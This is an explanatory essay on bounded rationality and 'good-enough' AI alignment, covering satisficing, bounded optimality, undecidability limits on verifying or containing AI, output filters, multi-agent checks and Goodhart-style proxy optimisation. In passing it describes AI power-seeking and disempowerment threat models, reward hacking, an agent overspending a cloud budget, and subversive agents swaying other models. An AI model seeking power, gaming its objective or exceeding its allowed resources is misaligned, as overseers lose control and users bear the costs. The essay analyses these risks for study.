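# Bounded Rationality and Good-Enough Alignment in AI

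## What it means to be boundedly rational, buggy or aligned well enough

Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited computation, information and time, which can lead an agent to choose something worse than the best available option. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe people and firms, and AI researchers later applied it to machines. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's objectives and behaviour match what the people it serves want. No real AI system reasons perfectly, and several formal results suggest that none can be perfectly aligned either. The practical question is whether such imperfection makes a catastrophe likely, or whether a flawed system can still be aligned well enough to avoid one.

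"Flawed" can mean several things here. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the AI agents now in use as programs that pursue a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. One of its examples is a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and purchases. Suppose a family asks such an assistant to keep the grocery bill down. It might pursue the wrong goal, buying lentils that nobody eats because its developers trained it to minimise the total on the receipt. It might pursue the right goal, cheap meals that the family likes, but do it badly, checking two shops and missing the sale at a third. Or its code might contain a mistake, so that it reads the price per kilo as the price per packet and orders forty kilos of rice.

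These faults need different repairs (a better objective, a longer search, a corrected line of code), but they also interact. For example, a shopping assistant that tries to spend as little as possible does less damage if it is bad at finding bargains. Much of the disagreement about imperfect AI is about how generally one fault limits the harm from another in this way.

### Choosing the best and choosing well enough

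Theorists measure these shortfalls against an ideal, the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent considers each action open to it, lists the outcomes that might follow, and gives each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted total. The value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(s | a) is the chance of *s* if the agent does *a*, and u(s) is the utility of *s*. A bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 is worth €5 on this reckoning, so an agent that cares only about money, and equally about every euro, accepts it.

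The rule owes its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out, an agent whose preferences meet three conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

- It can rank any two prospects, and its rankings never run in a circle.
- If it ranks Q between P and R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q.
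- Mixing the same further prospect into both sides of a comparison never reverses the ranking.

These conditions don't restrict what the agent prefers. An agent that wants a house full of lentils can satisfy all of them, so perfect rationality doesn't guarantee alignment. The condition about gambles also implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every risk of it. If R is a catastrophe, Q is the present state of affairs and P is some improvement, the agent will give up Q for a gamble between P and R, provided the chance of R is small enough.

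Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, when choices are complex. He proposed instead that people use an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. A man selling his house might consider any price above $15,000 satisfactory and accept the first such offer. Because offers arrive one at a time, he can't compare them all and pick the largest. His aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if none comes. By 1956 Simon was calling this satisficing. It can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In the two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one reduced the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

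Satisficing, as Simon originally defined it, is in one respect stricter than maximising. The agent looks for an action *all* of whose possible outcomes are satisfactory, so one foreseeable disaster rules an action out, however unlikely the disaster. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh it against the gains. Simon noticed the same caution in the students and friends to whom he gave a problem that offered very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They disliked the gamble and tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow. But the rule protects only against outcomes the agent foresees, and limited information and computation cause agents to miss some.

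Simon also worked out how a seller could set the aspiration level perfectly. The seller should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by waiting. If he must sell on Friday and expects $14,000 then, his threshold on Thursday is $14,000, and he can calculate Wednesday's threshold from Thursday's. But the calculation requires the probabilities of every offer on every remaining day, which is close to the knowledge Simon had set out to do without. A seller without those probabilities starts with a high aspiration level and adjusts it as offers come in.

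Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), granted that satisficing describes real decision makers but objected that it gives no general guidance for designing one. They wanted a standard that a designer could meet. Perfect rationality picks the best of all conceivable ways of turning observations into actions, including ways that no machine could carry out in time. Bounded optimality picks the best program from among those that a given machine can run:

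l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

where V is the expected utility of running the program across a set of environments *E*, each with its own probability. Chess shows the difference. A program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal, though nobody knows which it is.

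For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program. They modelled a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives, and considered decision rules that differ in quality and running time. For example, three rules might have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is exactly six seconds, the best program runs the 0.5 rule, because the 0.7 rule never finishes in time. If the deadline instead falls at random within ten seconds, a program that runs only the 0.7 rule finishes in time in 30% of cases and is worth 0.21 on average. A program that runs only the 0.5 rule is better despite its lower accuracy, because it finishes in half of cases and is worth 0.25.

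Bounded optimality is a better standard than perfect rationality for anyone who has to build something, but it is not a safety standard. The designer chooses the utility function in the definition, and the agent need not represent it. If the designer of a shopping agent specifies "smallest receipt", the bounded-optimal program is the one that best keeps the total down, even if that means buying only lentils. The definition also averages utility over environments, so a program can be optimal and still fail terribly in a rare one.

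### Limited ability, limited effort and mistakes

When people call an AI imperfectly rational, they may mean that it could not have found a better choice, that it stopped looking for one, or that it made a mistake. The encyclopedia entry *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) defines the term by inability alone, as the rationality of decision makers "of limited abilities". The grocery assistant is limited in this way when it has to choose among all the combinations of products, shops and menus for a month, because no computer could compare them all by dinner time.

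Limited effort is different because the agent could do better but doesn't. This can be sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone forced to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory of rational choice, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Sometimes the designers impose the limit, such as by telling the assistant to stop at the first acceptable basket under €80.

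An agent makes a mistake when its output differs from what its own procedure should have produced with the resources it had. For example, an assistant trying to buy the cheaper of two items makes a mistake if it has both prices and orders the more expensive one. A bug is a fault in code, data or configuration that makes a system differ from what its designers meant to build. Bugs are one cause of mistakes, but they can also corrupt the agent's objective.

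Faster hardware helps with limited ability. It does not change limited effort unless the designers choose to lift the limit, and it does not correct the misread price, so the assistant will make the same error sooner. The more important difference for catastrophe is how bad the resulting choice can be. An agent that stops searching early still chooses an option that meets its aspiration level, provided that it judges the options correctly. A mistake guarantees no such minimum, and the same faulty line of code could order forty kilos of rice or four thousand.

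Foster suggests judging an agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had when it decided. This standard rightly excuses limited ability, but it doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. In one of his cases, an agent monitoring a company's cloud servers notices an anomaly and responds by renting more machines and running paid diagnostics. The cost becomes apparent only after the budget is gone. He also describes failures in which each step was reasonable on its own but the sequence as a whole was not. An agent can therefore meet the standard at each step and still do something irreversible.

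### Competing bars for "good enough"

Good-enough alignment is imperfect alignment that keeps the chance of catastrophe below a stated level. The best-known proposals differ on what counts as a failure, and some don't state a level.

The engineer Ali Minai modelled his proposal on Simon's. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he argues that the most anyone can expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to cope with almost any situation, is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. In his view, this behaviour need not be optimal, and people should hold AGI to no higher standard than well-behaved humans and trained animals.

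His reason is that an agent must give up some safety to be useful. Obedience, reliability, honesty and transparency are among the attributes that make an agent safe. Minai lists thirteen others that make it perform well, including autonomy, creativity, imagination and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all thirteen, because no designer can foresee every situation, and an agent without them would choose badly and keep asking for approval. But those same attributes also enable an agent to deceive, disobey and do harm, and continued learning could erode the good behaviour it started with.

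The argument does not fully support its conclusion, because an agent that is able to do harm is not necessarily inclined to. A surgeon who knows how to kill is not dangerous for that reason. Minai does establish that nobody can make a useful general agent safe simply by making it incapable of harm. The trade-off is also uneven, since obedience plainly competes with autonomy, but it is hard to see how much honesty an agent must give up to be creative. The point about learning is the strongest, because it applies even to an agent that starts out well disposed.

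However, "almost always" is a very loose standard for preventing catastrophe, because an agent that behaves well a million times and then does one irreparable thing still meets it. People tolerate the occasional bite from a trained dog because one dog can do only limited damage and its owner can step in. Those reasons don't apply to the AGI agents Minai expects, which would out-think humans, copy their own minds and operate beyond constant supervision. He concedes that alignment may fail under stress or as the agent and its surroundings change, and that people must either live with this risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

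The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focuses on one kind of failure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first circulated in 2021. He considers whether advanced systems would be "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it, a system meets this standard if flaws in its objectives never lead it to gain or keep power in unintended ways, on any input it would encounter in deployment. The lentil-buying assistant passes, since wasting money is not seizing power. Some much worse systems might pass too, because Carlsmith sets aside existential catastrophes that arise from misalignment without power-seeking, or from AI that empowers the wrong people.

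The bar allows no exceptions within its scope, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. It is hard to know whether a system meets the bar, because nobody can list beforehand every input the system will encounter. A system that passes all its tests may still fail in a situation that comes up once in ten years. Carlsmith separates such a failure from its consequences, and makes it a further premise that misaligned systems, once deployed, go on to disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. People may or may not have time to notice the failure and intervene before then.

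Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, sets a low bar for alignment in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* quotes him as willing to accept a powerful AGI that completes one pivotal feat of superhuman engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He sets the bar this low to make clear that he isn't demanding perfect or provable safety. He thinks the alignment methods available then would probably leave no survivors, so it hardly matters whether the standard is strict or lenient.

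Taken literally, the bar would allow an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people. It also covers only a single task, and the risk compounds if the AGI is used again. Yudkowsky offers it as the minimum he would accept in an emergency, and it would be a poor rule for systems that run every day.

The same system can meet some of these standards and fail others. An AI that made a bid for power once in a million interactions, but whose operators had always caught it in time, would satisfy Minai's definition and fail Carlsmith's. Whether it met Yudkowsky's standard would depend on how likely the operators were to miss the next attempt.

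Even people who agreed on how well aligned a system must be would disagree about whether imperfect systems can meet that standard. Some think imperfection makes small errors dangerous, because a capable agent pushes a slightly wrong objective to extremes where little of value survives, and a single mistake at the wrong moment becomes permanent. Others think imperfection keeps errors small, because an agent that cannot search exhaustively, or does not try to, never reaches those extremes, and people have time to correct its mistakes.

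## Why perfect rationality and perfect alignment are out of reach

Theorists have proved limits on how well a machine can reason, how reliably anyone can check what it will do, and how efficiently people and machines can come to agree about what people want. Few people dispute the older theorems behind these results. There is more disagreement about what the theorems imply for a particular system, and published conclusions about this often go beyond what has been proved.

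### An ideal reasoner that no computer can run

An expected-utility maximiser needs a probability for every outcome, and the theory doesn't specify where those probabilities come from. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled this gap with AIXI, a formal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It assumes that some unknown computer program generates whatever it observes, and it scores a plan π by

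V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π),

where the sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced everything observed so far, ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan would collect if *q* were the real environment. A plan specifies a response to every possible observation up to some final step, and AIXI follows the plan with the highest score. The weights favour simple explanations. A 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth, a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

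To work out the sum, a computer would have to find the programs that fit the evidence. It could ignore the very long ones with little effect on the result, because they carry almost no weight. It could not ignore the short ones, but some of them print the next observation after a billion steps while others run forever and print nothing, and an observer can't tell the two kinds apart until the first kind finishes.

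Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will end. This is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then anyone could write a second program, Contrary, that takes a program's code, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own code, it loops if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. It is still obvious for many individual programs whether they will stop.

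AIXI is further out of reach than this alone suggests. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can keep revising a guess until it settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that no program can do this for AIXI's choices, because two plans can be so close in value that further computation may always reverse their order. They also showed that the guesses do settle if the action only has to be within a small margin ε of the best, so some of the difficulty comes from requiring the very best action.

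An agent that must act by a deadline can't rely on guesses that settle only eventually. Hutter also described a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. A computer can run this version, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen letters of ordinary text, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years per decision.

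Better algorithms help, but probably not in every case. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a partly hidden environment is PSPACE-hard, even for a planner with a full description of how the environment works. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast algorithm solves every case of a PSPACE-hard problem. Many real problems are easier than the worst case. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that considers a narrow family of environments and samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It learned to play simple poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man.

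So perfect rationality in AIXI's sense is impossible, and even a modest approximation by brute force is infeasible. Neither result prevents imperfect machines from performing very well. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing perfectly. The results also don't show how much harm an imperfect reasoner's errors will do, which could range from paying slightly more for groceries to emptying a bank account.

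### Why no checker works for every program

The halting problem also limits attempts to certify an AI system as safe. Suppose a company sells a checker that reads any program and always reports correctly whether that program will ever order a tonne of lentils. A customer who wants to know whether some program P halts can write a new program that runs P, with P blocked from placing orders itself, and then orders the lentils. The new program places the order if and only if P halts, so the checker's report would show whether P halts. Since no program can determine that for every P, no such checker exists.

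Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length, which anyone can check by looking.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This argument concerns arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program, that the state of the world can hand it any program to run, and that it can take an action that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain such a machine.

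In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected that people want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have even proved that an operating system meets its specification. So the fact that no method works for every program doesn't imply that nobody can verify a particular system, unless there is a further premise about that system.

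Alfonseca and colleagues do supply one by assuming that the machine can run any program. If it can, checking only one particular machine is no easier, because its inputs can include all the programs that a general checker would have to handle. An AI agent that writes and executes code comes close to meeting this assumption, and nobody can write a checker that correctly sorts every task such an agent might receive. CSER replies that engineers need not build an AI that executes arbitrary subroutines. They could limit which programs it runs, or for how long, or keep the payment password out of its reach. Alfonseca and colleagues think that restrictions tight enough for formal verification would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be true, but it is a forecast about engineering, and the theorem doesn't support it.

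The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They require a control strategy to block the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. The theorem does not apply to a stricter controller that permits an action only when it has a proof that the action is safe. Such a controller would block many harmless actions, possibly so many that people would switch it off, and engineers would have to build it to find out how many. Engineers could also accept a controller that sometimes permits harmful actions. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. That is a large concession to good-enough alignment, but it leaves open how anyone would measure the error rate.

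### Time limits and the cost of checking

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2^m states. If nothing outside disturbs it, someone could in principle watch it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for any one real machine, but this method is useless in practice because even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

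Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a general checker is impossible even if hardware is finite. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a result in logic that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Each finite machine may be checkable on its own, but no single method works for finite machines of every size. He claims that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The timid controller is not complete, a statistical test is not infallible, and an exhaustive search is not tractable.

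In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose instead to build AI systems from components that are guaranteed to have a given property. If every permitted way of combining the components preserves that property, then every system built this way has it, and there are infinitely many such systems.

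Halting is the simplest example. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes, however many layers it has, because each layer only multiplies, adds and applies fixed functions. Its alignment is therefore decidable, given a "judge" function that marks each pair of input and output as acceptable or not, because one can run the network on every possible input and apply the judge to every result. But if inputs are *L* bits long, there are 2^L of them. For a shopping request of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, *L* is 320, and 2³²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A time limit guarantees halting for an agent that works in a loop or runs its own code, which removes the undecidability but still leaves an astronomically large number of runs to check. The agent can also do harm within the time limit, such as emptying a bank account.

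Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs instead of checking the network in advance. A judge examines each output the network produces, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system never emits anything the judge rejects, whatever the network does. The filter controls what the system emits without anyone having to predict what the network will produce, whereas discussions of undecidability tend to conflate control with prediction.

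The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. A shopping assistant can always reply that it needs to ask first, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour may have no harmless default. A judge that checks outputs one at a time might also approve every purchase by Foster's cloud-monitoring agent and miss the overspending.

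People who cannot check every input can still test a sample. If a system has a failure rate of 3 in *n*, the chance that it passes all of *n* random tests is about 5%. A million tests without a failure therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below three in a million. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Even then, an assistant that handled ten million orders a day could still fail about thirty times a day. That may be good enough for grocery orders, but irreversible failures would have to be so rare that ordinary testing could not confirm the rate.

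### Managed misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from the same theorems. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, they claim to prove that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They argue that since misalignment is inevitable, people should make use of it by running many AI agents with different aims that keep one another in check.

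The proof, in the Supplementary Information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, uses a language-model agent that simulates a program as part of its internal processing. The agent's outputs settle to a constant if the program halts and keep changing if it never does. Anyone who could always tell whether an agent's outputs will settle could therefore solve the halting problem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that the question is undecidable for any language-model agent, and that steering an AI is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

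The construction is valid for the agent it describes, but it doesn't support the inferences drawn from it. An undecidable class can contain any number of members that are easy to decide, as CSER had pointed out five years earlier. Settling down is also different from being aligned, since an agent could settle on a harmful answer or alternate forever between two harmless ones. And steering an agent doesn't require predicting everything it might do, as the filter of Melo and colleagues illustrates. The appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem has a similar gap. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, but it doesn't follow that these include the truths about a particular AI system's safety.

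The proposal could still be good even if its proof is too weak. "Managed misalignment" gives each agent a different principle, such as getting the best outcomes, obeying rules, seeking truth or exploring novelty. According to the supplement, if the agents' objectives are independent, the probability that *all* of them turn harmful falls exponentially with their number. With five agents and a 10% chance for each, it is one in 100,000. But the probability that *at least one* turns harmful rises with the number of agents, to 41% in the same example. Which figure matters depends on whether four well-behaved agents can stop a fifth, which the calculation does not address. Independence is also doubtful, because developers train most language models on overlapping text with similar methods, and a shared flaw would affect all of them at once.

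For evidence, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged two versions of ten debates on ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources. In one version, a human expert tried to provoke models that the researchers class as proprietary, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both superseded by the time the paper appeared. The other version used open models, and the researchers instructed two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to argue for subversive positions. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes, and the experiment produced 1,029 comments. To detect changes of opinion, the researchers combined measures of each comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity.

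The proprietary models mostly kept their positions and stayed within a few clusters of ideas. The open models changed their positions often, mainly under the influence of the two subversive ones, and their debates covered more than twelve clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, because it prevents all the agents from converging on one harmful view.

The same result could equally be a warning. If a subversive agent can persuade a model to change its position, that model may not be a dependable check on the agent, and the paper reports that the provocations led to riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. The comparison also varied both the type of model and its opponent, because the proprietary models faced a human and the open ones faced other models. Most importantly, the agents only talked and never tried to seize or destroy anything, so the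 debates could not test whether diverse agents would prevent a catastrophe.

### The cost of agreeing on what people want

Even a perfect reasoner that anyone could verify would have to learn what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how much communication that takes. The paper models alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some artificial, about *M* objectives. Each objective is a function that gives each of the *D* possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. For the shopping assistant, the score might be how pleased the family would be with a certain basket, and the state might include what is in the fridge and who is coming to dinner.

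The agents begin with different information and possibly different prior beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns announcing their current estimate of the score. After each announcement, the others rule out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different estimate. The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

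For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi proves that this always succeeds within a number of messages on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The first term is the cost of reaching a shared set of prior beliefs, and the second is the cost of agreeing once they have it. With one person, one AI and one objective, the bound simplifies to roughly D + 1/(ε²δ²), as Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, works out. Suppose the right basket depends on a number of yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. Each extra fact doubles *D*. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, and the bound grows as follows (taking the unstated constants as 1):

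| Yes-or-no facts | States (D) | Messages | Time at one message a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,024 | 3 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,058,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

These figures are upper bounds, so a good protocol may need far fewer messages. They depend on *D* only because the agents start with different priors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, here 1,000, however many states there are. Nayebi thinks models trained largely on human data may begin with priors close to ours, which would help a good deal.

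Nayebi proves that under any protocol, the agents must in the worst case exchange at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits. For example, suppose there are two agents and the score depends on a number that only one of them knows. If every value in a range is equally likely, the other agent needs about log₂(100), or 6.6, bits to place the number within 1% of the range, whatever protocol they use. The lower bound includes the factor M because each objective needs its own bits.

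The factor N² is less well supported. The proof in the 2025 version counts log(1/ε) bits for each pair of agents and adds up the pairs, but one message can inform many pairs. In the proof's example, the agents have to agree on a sum. They could do this by passing a running total down the line and back, and the number of bits they send would grow roughly as N·log(N/ε). This doesn't affect the case of one person and one AI.

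Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows if the number of separate objectives is exponentially large, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. He doesn't show that human values are like this. For a thousand objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 1%, the lower bound that holds for every protocol is around 27,000 bits, or about a page of text, so that bound alone is not a great obstacle.

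A stronger lower bound, of order M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)), does grow with the number of states, *D*. The term ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, so the dependence on *D* disappears when the priors are identical. This bound applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit of a message can shift the listener's beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents build their common prior in one specified way. It might not hold for other protocols.

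The results so far assume agents with unlimited computation. Nayebi's bounded agents can only score a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs, and their messages contain some noise. He proves that they still eventually agree, but his bound on the time this takes includes the factor B^(N²D), where *B* is the number of samples an agent draws at each step of a simulated conversation. With ε at 0.1, *B* must be at least 400. For two agents (*N* = 2) and three yes-or-no facts, which make eight states (*D* = 8), the factor is at least 400³², or about 10⁸³. Each additional state multiplies it by at least another 26 billion.

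Numbers this large suggest that the bound is very loose, and Nayebi's own example confirms it. He also considers agents whose conversation an outside observer could not tell apart from one between perfect reasoners. The 2025 version gives an example with two such agents who have a common prior and very lenient tolerances, in a world with only one possible state, where there is nothing to disagree about. The resulting number of operations still has 26 billion digits. In the 2026 version, the corresponding number has about 19 trillion digits because the constants in the proof changed.

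The general bound is so large because it assumes no structure in the world. If twenty facts are independent, an agent can consider them one by one and never needs to list the million combinations. The 2025 version makes this point with a similar example, and adds that few real problems separate this way. Most fall somewhere in between. For example, what is in the fridge depends on who came to dinner yesterday, but not on much else.

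The result for bounded agents most relevant to catastrophe is a lower bound on the number of samples needed to find rare states. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ only over something with a very small probability, ν. Agents who learn by sampling need on the order of 1/ν samples to encounter it, so if ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, the number of samples grows exponentially. He infers that "reward hacking", in which an AI scores well on the stated objective without doing what people meant, is inevitable somewhere in any large space of possibilities. The proposition shows only that sampling leaves rare states unexamined. For reward hacking to occur, the AI must also find those states, despite its own limited computation, and have something to gain there.

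A person and an AI can also agree in Nayebi's sense and still disagree where it matters most. A state with a one-in-a-billion chance barely changes an average, so their expected scores can be within ε of each other while they hold opposite views about what to do in that state. Nayebi notes that a suitable objective can account for rare events, but someone has to think of including them. The model also assumes that all the agents are honest, want to agree, and know what the others can distinguish. He argues that this is a best case because whatever is hard under these conditions will be at least as hard with deceptive or careless agents. That is reasonable for agents facing the same worst-case problem, but the problems people give to machines may be much easier than the worst case.

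Nayebi advises choosing a few objectives that nearly everyone shares and concentrating oversight on the states where errors would be most harmful. He has since proposed corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, as one such objective. A family could leave the menus vague but state clearly that the assistant must never spend more than €200 without asking. This works well for dangers that people can name in advance, but the rare state in Nayebi's construction is one that neither agent has yet sampled, and a family can't write a rule about a danger they haven't thought of.

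## How strong optimisation enlarges a small error in an AI's objective

Any objective that people write down or train into a machine will differ somewhat from what they want. The machine therefore pursues a proxy objective, which only approximates the intended one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even a small difference can be ruinous. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail.

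Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might place no value on conscious experience and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every one would.

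Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead an agent to value novelty as people do. In his account, an agent that wants the highest total will try new things only until exploring stops being useful, and then repeat the best thing it has found. People want some novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a peculiarity of human evolution that most possible minds would lack.

Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values produces an outcome of little or no value. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this claim more than it argues for it, and he says the full defence takes up about three-quarters of his earlier posts.

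### Why a maximiser finds the mistakes

In a later essay on human and machine values, Carlsmith writes that the closest thing he has found to a formal argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it is strongly optimised. In a small set of familiar options, a slightly wrong objective and the right one may rank things in much the same way. A powerful agent searches a far larger set, where the two rankings may diverge, and it picks whichever option scores highest on the wrong objective.

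Suppose the shopping assistant predicts how much a family will enjoy each possible basket, and that true enjoyment is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The predictions are exact, except that the assistant wrongly rates one basket in a thousand, picked at random, at 11. It buys the highest-rated basket among those it considers. The last two columns show the family's average enjoyment of the chosen basket, depending on what the misjudged baskets are really like.

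| Baskets considered | Chance that one is misjudged | Enjoyment if misjudged baskets are ordinary | Enjoyment if they are inedible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Every row has the same error rate but a different optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the system selects for outcomes that score highly on its objective. A little pressure helps a great deal because the predictions are nearly always right. With more pressure, the assistant almost always finds a basket that it has overrated. Underrating a basket does much less harm because the assistant buys another that is nearly as good.

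If the misjudged baskets are ordinary, heavy searching brings the family back to 5, the average for a basket chosen at random. This fits the argument that once a very high score carries no information about true value, the best-scoring option is worth no more than a random one. The family can tolerate this result because a random basket of groceries still provides dinner. But Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that rearranges all the matter it can reach, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

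Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two objectives diverge. In the grocery example, they diverge because a few errors are large. If every prediction were within half a point of the truth, the family would never lose more than one point, however many baskets the assistant considered. An objective with small errors everywhere can therefore do much less harm under strong optimisation than one that is right almost everywhere but has a few large errors.

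### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model Yudkowsky's kind of error, in which the objective omits something people care about. In their model, the world has *L* attributes. People always prefer more of each one, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's proxy counts only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the agent raises it as far as it can.

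One of their examples is a platform that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feasible state sets each at 5, for a total of 20. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

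Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, so anyone who judged the system by its first few months would call it a success. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

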